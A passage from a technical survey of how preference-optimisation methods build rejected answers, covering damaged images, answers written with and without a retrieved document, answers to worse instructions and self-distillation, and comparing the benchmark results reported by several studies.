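### Lowering the loss on the wrong side

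The image loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, so training can reduce it by raising the answer's reward under the real image or lowering it under the damaged one. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen answer is "green". Making "green" 22,000 times less likely under the damaged photo cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, even if nothing changes under the real photo. Users would see no benefit, because they send real photos. Reinforcement learning methods that reward a difference between answers to intact and masked images face a similar risk.

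The anchor pushes up the chosen answer's reward under the real image, but it does not stop training from lowering that answer's reward under the damaged image. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that deliberately lowering the reward under the damaged image does not help. They added a term that forced the rejected answer's reward below zero, and 29.3% of Bunny's responses on Object HalBench then contained a hallucination. When they also forced the chosen answer's reward below zero under the damaged image, the figure rose to 34.7%.

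The loss that Feng and colleagues use in practice almost requires movement on the damaged side. It drops the reference model and works with the average log probability per token:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - h(m_w,y_w) + h(m_l,y_w)\bigr), \qquad h(m,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma = 4.5$. An average log probability cannot exceed zero. If the chosen answer starts at −0.5 per token with the real image, improvement there can supply at most 0.5 towards the required gap. To bring the loss to zero, the model must lower the average under the damaged image to −4.5 or less, a typical probability of about 1% per token, including words such as "the". The damaged copy has lost only 9% of its area. Training need not reach that point, especially as this loss has a weight of only 0.2, but it pushes in that direction.

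Feng and colleagues also argue that a wider gap provably makes the model more sensitive to the image. Their derivation has a second term, for how the rejected answer's probability changes between the two images, but they treat it as less important. If training makes both answers less likely under the damaged image by the same factor, the gap widens but the second term exactly cancels the gain, so the model is no better at telling the right answer from the wrong one.

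### How to damage the image

An idealised version of the image loss shows why the type of damage matters. Fix an answer $y$, and suppose the real and damaged images in each comparison are independent draws. By the same argument as for DPO's optimum, the best reward is

$$\hat r^*(m,y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{real}}(m \mid y)}{P_{\text{damaged}}(m \mid y)} + C(y).$$

Comparing the same answer under both images measures how easily one can tell a real image from a damaged one. If every damaged image is a black rectangle, the model can get every comparison right by making the chosen answers unlikely for black rectangles, without learning anything about real photos.

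Three studies compared types of damage. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combined the image comparison with text losses at finer scales, including one that gives extra weight to the passages where the two answers differ. *MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write alt text, the short descriptions of online images for blind people, using seven comparisons that vary the image, the accompanying post and the description separately and together. Feng and colleagues made 30 versions of each image, each with a random 9% covered, and kept the one that the image encoder CLIP rated least similar to the original, assuming it had lost the most important content.

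In the table, the CHiP column gives the percentage of Object HalBench responses that contain a hallucination. The MCM-DPO column gives CIDEr, which measures overlap with descriptions that users wrote. The last two columns, both for PEA-DPO, give the percentage of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination and the MMHal-Bench score.

| Damaged image | CHiP (lower is better) | MCM-DPO (higher is better) | PEA-DPO, AMBER (lower is better) | PEA-DPO, MMHal-Bench (higher is better) |
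|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.9 | 208.0 | | |
| Random crop | 5.8 | 205.2 | 11.3 | 2.69 |
| Rotation | 7.8 | 191.4 | 12.5 | 2.47 |
| All black | 9.4 | 200.4 | 12.3 | 2.90 |
| Unrelated image | 10.9 | 194.7 | | |
| 30% of blocks masked | | | 14.1 | 2.64 |
| Key region masked | | | 10.3 | 3.03 |

CHiP gives the clearest evidence against black and unrelated images. Its hallucination rate was 9.2% without any image comparison, and using either kind of image did not lower it. Wang and colleagues found hallucinations in 40.7% of responses with unrelated images, compared with 27.0% with their preferred crops. Both groups explain that such images are too easy to tell apart from the originals.

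The other two studies support only part of this ranking. In the alt-text experiments, black images scored close to noise and beat crops on every measure except CIDEr. The paper's figures for unrelated images match those for a version without pairwise comparisons on all four measures, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. In PEA-DPO, black images beat crops on MMHal-Bench but lost to them on AMBER.

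Masking the key region did best on every measure in PEA-DPO, but the random mask differed from it in size as well as position. A random mask over 9% of the image would have been a fairer control than one over 30% of the blocks. CLIP also chose the region without seeing the question, so the mask could miss what the answer depends on. A poorly chosen image comparison can be worse than none. The model scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench without the comparison, and lower when it used crops, rotation or masked blocks.

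Damage can also be too slight. A lightly noised photo of a green banana still shows a green banana, but the loss treats "green" as the wrong answer for it. In *CHiP*, Fu and colleagues describe this as ambiguity in the preference label. It is the image counterpart of a false negative, and it could also explain why rotation does poorly, since turning a banana does not change its colour. *CHiP* got its best results at 500 steps of noise. In the *MCM-DPO* experiments, CIDEr rose from 188.3 at 300 steps to 208.0 at 700, then fell only to 204.2 at 1,000, so too little noise did more harm than too much.

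The best crop size is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe their preferred damage as cropping less than 20% of the image. This could mean that they keep less than 20%, which would be severe damage, or that they remove less than 20%, which would be mild.

### Results from other groups

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, retrained mDPO and CHiP on about 5,000 preference pairs, using each method's published settings. The table shows accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers that follow prior knowledge instead of the picture.

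| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 70.5 | 64.7 |
| DPO | 55.6 | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| mDPO | 47.3 | 67.4 | 62.9 |
| CHiP | 52.0 | 66.1 | 62.1 |
| Three unrelated images | 55.9 | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| Three selected images | 57.5 | 71.2 | 65.5 |

Both methods did worse than plain DPO on all three models, although CHiP hallucinated less than DPO on MMHal-Bench for two of them. The methods also differed in settings such as $\beta$, so the image loss may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, the image loss's advantage disappeared under a different setup, which makes it weak evidence that the loss is generally better.

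The last two rows compare the real image with three others at once. Using three random photos gave about the same accuracy as DPO, which matches CHiP's result for unrelated images. Li and colleagues' method picks three photos that differ from the original in different ways, such as object, colour or layout, and it did slightly better.

### A term that does not cancel

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object that the image loss does not follow from DPO's derivation. The term $\beta \log Z$ cancels in DPO because both answers share one input, but two images have different values of $Z$, which is called the partition function. The probability of preferring $m_w$ to $m_l$ for the same answer should therefore be

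$$\sigma\left(\hat r(m_w,y) - \hat r(m_l,y) + \beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}\right),$$

and mDPO leaves out the last term.

In the banana example, let $\beta = 1$, and give "green" a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0, whichever image the model is given. The reference model outputs "green" half the time with the photo, so $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86$. It outputs "green" a tenth of the time with the damaged copy, so $Z = 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17$. The missing term is $\log(1.86/1.17) = 0.46$. The true rewards are equal, so the optimal policy for them has an implicit reward gap of −0.46, which the image loss would penalize as an error. The size of the missing term varies from pair to pair.

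This objection to calling the loss DPO is sound, but the loss can be justified another way. Condition contrastive alignment, the method for image generators described earlier, also compares matched and mismatched inputs, and in its theory the reward is a classifier's score. The image loss can similarly train a model to recognise which image belongs to an answer.

Deng and colleagues tried to measure the harm. Training on the image comparison scored 1.97 points lower than DPO when the images were made from text descriptions, and 0.56 points lower when they were locally edited. But the two losses also teach different things, so the missing term may not be the cause. A closer control included both images in the input and changed only which one the prompt referred to. Restoring the mismatch in that control did less harm.

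### Two images in one context

Their alternative, in-context visual contrastive optimization (IC-VCO), shows the model both images at once, in random order. The prompt specifies which image to answer from. Suppose one photo shows a green banana and the other a yellow one. If the prompt refers to the green banana, "green" is the chosen answer and "yellow" the rejected one, and the roles swap if it refers to the other photo. Both answers in each comparison have the same input, so $Z$ cancels.

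The swap also removes the text-only solution. The two photos form a counterfactual pair, meaning the question stays the same but one changed fact changes the correct answer. A fixed preference for "green" is therefore right in one comparison and wrong in the other. The images do not have to be in the same context for this to work. SymMPO, an earlier method that Deng and colleagues credit with identifying the mismatch, compares the two answers under each image separately, and $Z$ cancels there too.

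Users normally send one image, so IC-VCO also trains with single-image DPO and with anchors. Another loss moves the single-image preference towards the two-image preference, but only when the two-image preference is correct and more confident.

The second part of the proposal is to make contrasting images by editing the original photos. Earlier methods often generated them from text descriptions, which also changed the background, lighting and style. A model can then reject an answer because the picture looks artificial. Deng and colleagues had one model plan a small change and another edit the photo, then rewrote only the words of the answer that the edit made false, producing 19,453 usable examples. On CLIP's similarity scale, the edited images averaged 94.7 against the originals, compared with 72.9 for generated images. The edited pairs were harder for models to rank during training, as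 expected if the edits removed an easy cue.

The table gives the average over five benchmarks for two open models.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | Edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| SymMPO | 61.5 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

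Edited images helped every method, though often by less than a point. On LLaVA-OneVision, plain DPO with edited images beat mDPO with generated ones, so better data can matter more than a better loss. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, about two thirds of IC-VCO's lead over SymMPO with edited images came from BLINK, a test of visual perception. Many BLINK questions contain several images, and IC-VCO is the only one of these methods that trains on that format.

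Here mDPO beat DPO, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests, though this may be due to the anchor. Removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered its average from 63.4 to 61.2, more than removing any other component tested. IC-VCO was also weak on relations between objects. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images, its AMBER score for relations fell from 74.5 to 70.5. Deng and colleagues suggest this is partly because only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

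### Comparing the strength of a preference

A third option is to compare how strongly the model prefers the right answer under each input. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, define the margin $\Delta(x) = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ and the contextual preference gain

$$\text{CPG} = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x').$$

In the main experiments, $x$ contains an image, a question and an accurate caption, and $x'$ lacks only the caption. Each margin compares two answers to the same input, so $Z$ cancels. Making both answers less likely under $x'$ by the same factor leaves the gain unchanged, so the model cannot improve the objective this way, as it can with mDPO.

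For models trained with DPO and two of its variants, the gain was close to zero, so the caption barely changed their preferences. Across models, a higher gain went with less hallucination. That correlation doesn't show that raising the gain reduces hallucination, so Ko and colleagues trained for it directly. The loss of their method, context-calibrated DPO (C²-DPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log\sigma(\text{CPG}) + \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x').$$

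The model could still raise the gain by preferring the wrong answer more when the caption is missing. The last term discourages this by also rewarding a preference for the right answer without the caption. The table shows the percentage of responses on Object HalBench that contain a hallucination.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| With the guard only | 7.1 | 3.3 |
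| With the gain only | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| With both (C²-DPO) | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Rewarding the gain without the guard did not help one model and harmed the other, as one would expect if training partly acted on the wrong side of the comparison. Using both brought only small improvements. Object HalBench normally uses 300 images, so the difference for LLaVA is about three responses. Adding captions to the training prompts had already produced a much larger reduction, lowering LLaVA's hallucination rate from 27.4% under plain DPO to 5.9%. The calibration helped more when captions were unreliable. With half of each caption masked at random during training, the hallucination rate was 13.0% for DPO with captions and 8.4% for C²-DPO.

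The guard makes sense when the caption is missing because the image still shows which answer is right. If the image were missing instead, nothing in the input would favour "green" over "yellow". Rewarding the model for preferring "green" would then teach it to choose answers from the text alone, which mDPO was designed to prevent.

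## Answers given without the source document as rejected answers

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model should answer from these passages even if they contradict what it learned in training. A company's refund policy, for example, may have changed since then.

An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports it, whether or not it is true. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) gives the example of a patient record that lists pneumonia treated with antibiotics. A summary that names amoxicillin may be right, since doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but the record doesn't support that detail.

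### Answering with and without the passage

*SSFO* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the image pipeline to documents. The researchers took 900 questions, each with a passage, from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. The model answered each question once with the passage and once without it. Both prompts told it to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure, and the researchers discarded those replies. They then used DPO to train the model on about 800 pairs to prefer the answer written with the passage. During this training, the prompt included the passage for both answers. No person or stronger model judged the answers.

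The table shows scores in percent before and after training. NQ-Swap alters each passage to support an answer different from the real one. In MemoTrap, the model must give a well-known saying an unusual ending. NQ-Open uses ordinary supporting passages. For ELI5, which requires long explanations, the score is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged fully faithful.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ-Open | ELI5 |
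|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.5 → 81.2 | 73.6 → 76.3 | 80.2 → 84.4 | 59.8 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 → 84.2 | 54.2 → 57.7 | 82.3 → 83.9 | 41.3 → 54.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 → 86.7 | 34.3 → 37.2 | 79.1 → 87.5 | 52.1 → 80.6 |

These are large gains for so little data, and 400 to 500 pairs were enough for 85% of the average improvement. Some of the gain may come from copying. The first three tests count a response as correct if it contains the expected words anywhere, so a model that repeats the passage will usually pass. In one of Tang and colleagues' own examples, the question is what cultural imperialism is often called. The trained model replied with most of a sentence from the passage, with "soft power" in the middle. A model trained with another method answered more directly that cultural imperialism is also known as the use of soft power. Tang and colleagues label the copied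 sentence faithful and the direct answer only partly faithful.

General abilities held up well. On FollowBench, which counts how many successive difficulty levels of instructions a model can follow, Llama's average rose from 2.54 to 2.70 and Qwen's from 2.68 to 2.70. Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the model's predictions without the document at every token, cut Llama's score to 0.92. The training data were in English, but Llama also improved on questions in Spanish (78.6 to 83.1%) and Chinese (78.8 to 84.9%).

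### Where the probability goes

Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Razin and colleagues described this effect, called likelihood displacement, and Tang and colleagues argue that it helps here. The preferred answer is imperfect because the model blends the passage with its memory, so a fall in that answer's probability could mean that the remembered parts are disappearing.

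Their argument uses Razin and colleagues' formula for one-word answers. If $W_z$ is the vector the model uses to score token $z$, then at each moment of training

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z) \propto W_z \cdot \left(W_{\text{passage}} - W_{\text{memory}}\right),$$

where the two vectors in brackets belong to the token that the passage supports and the token that memory suggests. Tokens from the passage should align with the first vector and gain probability, while remembered ones should lose it.

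This was checked on MemoTrap, where one prompt asks for a quote that ends in "right" and begins "If you want a thing done right, do it". The memorized ending is "yourself". After training, the requested words became more likely and the memorized ones less likely, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. The probabilities of other words barely changed.

The direction of the shift supports their account, but the correlation adds little evidence, because when two words hold most of the probability, one can hardly gain without the other losing. The formula also does not guarantee a good outcome, since in Razin and colleagues' experiment the same mechanism moved probability from "No" to "Yes".

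A variant multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by $\lambda = 1.5$ (1.3 for Qwen), which penalizes the rejected answer more strongly. It raised Mistral's MemoTrap score from 37.2 to 46.9% but lowered its NQ-Swap score from 86.7 to 85.5%. Llama improved on all four tests in the table, but its FollowBench average fell from 2.70 to 2.50.

### Other ways to produce the unfaithful answer

Three other methods also train against unfaithful text but produce it differently. SCOPE, by Duong and colleagues, mixes writing done with and without the source. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces RHIO, which disables part of the network. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) alters the facts in the document. In each method, the faithful and unfaithful answers also differ in some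 other way.

| Method | Faithful answer | Unfaithful answer | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSFO | Model's answer with the passage | Model's answer without it | Opening phrases, layout |
| SCOPE | Reference text from a dataset | Mix of tokens written with and without the source | Author, breaks in the flow |
| RHIO | Answer from a dataset | Model's answer with copying disabled | Author |
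| Context-DPO | Template with the altered fact | Template with the real fact | Truth, familiarity |

The two answers in an SSFO pair can differ in style, although Tang and colleagues say there is no style gap because one model writes both. In their example about cleaning a computer screen, the preferred answer opens with "Based on the passages" and continues as a numbered list, while the rejected one is ordinary prose. A model can lower the loss on such a pair by mentioning the passages more often.

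SCOPE is for tasks such as summarising articles or describing tables. Duong and colleagues first fine-tune a model on half of a dataset. For the other half, the preferred answer is the dataset's own answer, and the rejected answer is generated one token at a time. With probability $\alpha$, the next token comes from the original model, which is given only the text so far. Otherwise, it comes from the fine-tuned model, which is also given the source.

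Results were best with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6. With too little blind text, the two answers were so similar that training lowered the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself. With too much, the answers were so easy to tell apart that the model learned almost nothing. This matches SeVa's finding that medium damage to an image works best.

With SCOPE, Llama-2-7B's score on an automatic measure of support from the source rose from 56.3 to 65.1 on BBC news summaries and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical articles. Word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.9 to 27.6 on the news data, so the model's summaries became less similar to the references, even though these were the preferred answers in training. When human annotators compared 125 table descriptions, they found SCOPE's more faithful in 40% of cases and ordinary fine-tuning's in 15%, with ties in the rest.

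RHIO leaves the document in the prompt but makes the model worse at using it by disabling retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy from the supplied text. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information between token positions. Huang and colleagues switched off the 100 heads most responsible for copying, and the resulting errors resembled the model's natural ones. Switching off random other heads had no significant effect on faithfulness.

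RHIO fine-tunes the model on both kinds of answer instead of using DPO, with a marker in front of each answer labeling it as faithful or unfaithful. At generation time, the model starts from the faithful marker, and the program subtracts the predictions of a second run that starts from the unfaithful marker. On questions whose documents contain the answer, 73.0% of Llama-2-7B's statements were supported after fine-tuning on faithful answers alone, 80.0% with the marked unfaithful answers added, and 82.4% with the subtraction too. The first two figures use the same faithful answers, so the unfaithful ones account for most of the gain.

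Huang and colleagues also compared sources of unfaithful answers. Swapping names or relations in a correct answer helped only slightly, prompting for unfaithful answers worked better, and disabling the heads worked best. Unfaithful answers from the model's own network also helped more than those from another model.

Context-DPO controls the wording most tightly, because its preferred and rejected answers follow the same sentence templates. Bi and colleagues start from true facts, have GPT-4 write passages that contain them, then replace the key names. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question is who leads the country of Moore's citizenship. The preferred answer is Komšić, and the rejected one is Charles III.

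On questions with one altered fact, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% after. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone reached only 24.8%, and a carefully worded prompt reached 58.0%, so the rejected answers were essential here. But in every pair, the preferred answer is false in the real world and the rejected one is true, so a model could do well by choosing whichever answer is less familiar to it. That habit would be harmful wherever a document and the model's memory agree.

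### When the document is wrong

All these methods could produce a model that follows any document, including a false or irrelevant one. Their main tests would not reveal this, because a model scores well on NQ-Swap and on the questions from Bi and colleagues by repeating a false passage, and Huang and colleagues deliberately used documents sufficient to answer the question.

How much this matters depends on the quality of the documents. Suppose the passages are right for 90% of questions, the model's memory is right for 60%, the two are independent, and the model follows any passage it receives. Out of 100 questions, only the passage is right in 36 and only the model's memory is right in 6. SSFO prefers the answer given with the passage in all 42 of these pairs, so it prefers the wrong answer in one of every seven. If only half the passages are right, the counts become 20 and 30, and SSFO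 prefers the wrong answer in most of these pairs.

Retrieval preference optimization (*RPO*; Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) chooses the preferred answer by correctness. The model again answers each question with and without retrieved text, but the researchers compare both answers with the known correct one and keep the question only if exactly one is right. They prefer the answer with retrieved text if the text helped and contains the correct answer, and the answer from memory if the text misled the model. This removes the false negatives but requires a dataset with known answers.

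Yan and colleagues also add a term to the DPO loss. With $D$ as the retrieved text, $|D|$ its length in tokens and $x$ the question, it is

$$\pm\frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)}.$$

The sign is positive if the text helped and negative if it misled, so training makes helpful texts more likely given the question and misleading ones less likely. They justify the term partly with Deng and colleagues' objection to mDPO, that $Z$ does not cancel when the two inputs differ. But their own loss, like SSFO's, scores both answers with the document, so $Z$ cancels without the extra term. The new term does not contain the answer, so it can affect the choice of answer only through the weights that the two tasks share.

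Even so, it seems to help. The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B. The last column covers PopQA questions for which all the retrieved text was wrong.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA, wrong text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the selected questions | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 19.3 |
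| Fine-tuning, then the full method | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 23.5 |

Plain DPO on pairs selected by correctness did little to teach the model to resist wrong text, raising accuracy on questions with such text by less than a point. The full method added about four more points but still failed on three quarters of those questions.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), whose method is also abbreviated SCOPE, changes only the data. It uses a balanced mix of prompts with misleading, correct, irrelevant or no added context, marks the correct answer as preferred in all four cases, and then runs ordinary DPO. A model that follows every context fails on the misleading prompts, but one that ignores every context would still do well on any question it can solve alone. The design therefore suits reasoning problems better than questions whose answers appear only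 in the document.

### When the document lacks the answer

A document can also be accurate without answering the question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 questions that each come with two contexts. One contains enough information to answer the question. The other is nearly the same, but the researchers removed, blurred or replaced the key information. The model should answer in the first case and say "I don't know" in the second.

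Of 39 open models, 35 were clearly more likely to answer when the context lacked the evidence than to abstain when the context contained it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48.7% of questions with insufficient context and abstained on 8.7% of those with sufficient context. All the models sometimes gave the correct answer from memory after the evidence was removed, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. Models often answered more of the insufficient versions when allowed to reason at length. Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of them without reasoning and 56.6% with it, though Qwen3.5-9B answered fewer with reasoning.

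Zhang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO and an explicit reward for abstaining:

| Context | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

They first varied the sources of the sufficient and insufficient contexts. In two runs, each kind came entirely from its own dataset, one with multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, and the other with single-hop questions, which need only one. In the third run, every question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, show what the model learned in each run.

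| Training | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: abstained with evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: abstained with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

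In the mismatched runs, the model learned to recognise the dataset and answered or abstained accordingly. The paired run removed that shortcut, and the share of multi-hop questions on which the model handled both versions correctly rose from 30.0% to 61.0%. The paired run also drew both kinds of context from both datasets, which may have been enough to remove the shortcut without pairing. A run with the same balance of datasets but different questions for each kind of context would show whether the pairing matters.

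The ratio of insufficient to sufficient contexts also had a strong effect. Training only on insufficient contexts made the models abstain so often that they almost never got both versions of a question right. Training only on sufficient contexts made both Llama models answer every question, with or without evidence. An even mix worked best for all three models in this test. SSFO's data are close to the sufficient-only case, because Tang and colleagues discarded every "I don't know", including those that a poor passage may have justified. SSFO's training is much lighter, so the effect is probably smaller, but none of its pairs has abstaining as the preferred response.

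### Obeying the document or weighing it

Zhang and colleagues give a reward of −1 when the model answers correctly from memory but the context is insufficient. This makes sense if the model should treat the document as the only authority and abstain when the document doesn't contain the answer. A legal assistant that must quote the supplied case law needs to behave this way. But a general assistant that searches the web should weigh the document against its memory and give whichever answer is more likely to be true.

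Contrasting answers given with and without the document can teach a model to use the document when it contains an answer. At the optimum of the DPO loss, training favours whatever the document made more likely, and SSFO's results show a shift in that direction after a few hundred pairs. Teaching the model to abstain takes additional examples in which the document doesn't contain an answer and "I don't know" is the preferred reply.

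This contrast cannot teach a model when to distrust a document, because the label depends only on whether the document was in the prompt. The answer given with the document is preferred whether the passage is true or false. The missing information has to come from outside the two runs, as when Yan and colleagues check both answers against a known answer.

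## Negatives produced by a worse instruction

Designers can also keep all the facts in the input and make only the instruction worse. They can omit the principles the model is meant to follow, or ask outright for the unwanted behaviour, as STIC did with its misleading prompts and as researchers do when they pair prompts to compute a steering vector. Unlike a model without its image, a model with a bad instruction still has everything it needs to answer well, so how bad its answer is depends on how it acts on the instruction.

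### Asking for a harmful answer

By 2023, developers could replace human annotators with a model that compared two of its own answers and picked the better one, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Because both answers came from the same prompt, they were often about equally good, and a small model's choice between them was mostly noise. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used two different prompts, with a short description in brackets before each reply, describing a harmless response in one and a harmful response in the other. They automatically labeled the reply to the prompt for a harmless response as the better one. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B.

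They followed two rules when writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the answers differ in little else. They advise designers to prioritize similarity, because training amplifies even a modest contrast.

People compared the models in pairs, with the two scores adding up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. For harmlessness, the method beat RLAIF by 5.62 to 3.38. Against ordinary fine-tuning on the positive answers alone, it scored 4.51 to 4.49 on harmlessness and 5.73 to 3.27 on helpfulness. The negative answers therefore seem to have added nothing to harmlessness and a good deal to helpfulness, though the method also used reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning did not.

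The automatic labels were better than the small model's own verdicts but still poor. On 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, the preference model trained on the automatic labels agreed with people about harmlessness 52.4% of the time, against 35.6% for RLAIF's. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the contrasting answers but had the model label which was better. When LLaMA-7B did the labelling, GPT-4 preferred the version with automatic labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. That fell to 55% with LLaMA-30B, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the version that used the model's own labels. Current models judge far better than LLaMA-30B did, so automatic labels now probably save computation more than they improve accuracy.

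### Leaving out the constitution

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) produced the rejected answers by leaving the instruction out. For each of 11 characters, such as a loving, sarcastic or malicious assistant, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, for example that the assistant finds thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its context, and these became the chosen answers. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answered the same prompts without the constitution, and these became the rejected answers. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ then trained the student to show the character by default. Two additional loss terms kept the student near its starting point and raised the probability of the chosen answers.

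The chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in author as well as in instruction. At DPO's optimum, training amplifies the ratio between the two distributions, which splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P_{\text{GLM}}(y \mid \text{constitution})}{P_{\text{student}}(y)} = \frac{P_{\text{GLM}}(y \mid \text{constitution})}{P_{\text{GLM}}(y)} \times \frac{P_{\text{GLM}}(y)}{P_{\text{student}}(y)}.$$

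The left-hand factor is the effect of the constitution, and the right-hand factor is the difference between the two models. All 11 characters share the right-hand factor, so differences between characters must come from their constitutions. Comparing one student before and after training mixes the two factors. For instance, the three students ranked about 150 personality traits much more alike after training on the loving constitution (the average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87), but they had also all learned from the same teacher.

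The capability tests show a similar problem. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. Yet Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, its score rose from 59.5 to about 70 with both. Because these changes barely depend on the character, they more likely come from the shared teacher or training prompts. If the student also wrote the chosen answers, with the constitution in its prompt, the chosen and rejected answers would have the same author.

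DPO was also only the first of two training stages. In the second, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then learned from them by ordinary fine-tuning. To test how firmly the character held, Maiya and colleagues let the original model give the first reply in a conversation and asked the trained one to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the character. For Llama, its F1 score, which is 1 when every identification is right, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. GLM 4.5 Air judged the full method more coherent than a system prompt in 89% of Llama's comparisons, but it may favour text that resembles its own.

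### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

A better instruction can also hold information that no user will ever supply. In on-policy self-distillation, a model solves a problem, and a copy of the same model that has the correct solution in its prompt scores every token of the attempt. If $s$ is the solution and $y_t$ the next token, the training signal is

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

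Training raises the probability of tokens for which this expression is positive and lowers the probability of the rest. The expression is the log ratio from contrastive decoding, with the solution in place of the image. Users attach images but not solutions, so the student learns to write as if it had information that it will lack in use.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how the extra information changes a model's writing. They took 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually got wrong and counted ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check".

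| In the prompt besides the problem | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, which left its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, at 51.0%, close to the original 54.8%. Fine-tuning it instead on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view cut its accuracy to 20.2%. Self-distillation on the model's own attempts also lowered the AIME score, by about 40%.

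The two training sets differ greatly in length, so the missing doubt may not be the whole cause. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of missing doubt separately by penalising the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell again, though by less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned two models on their own correct reasoning with the expressions of doubt suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. AIME has only 30 problems, so these are losses of two and four.

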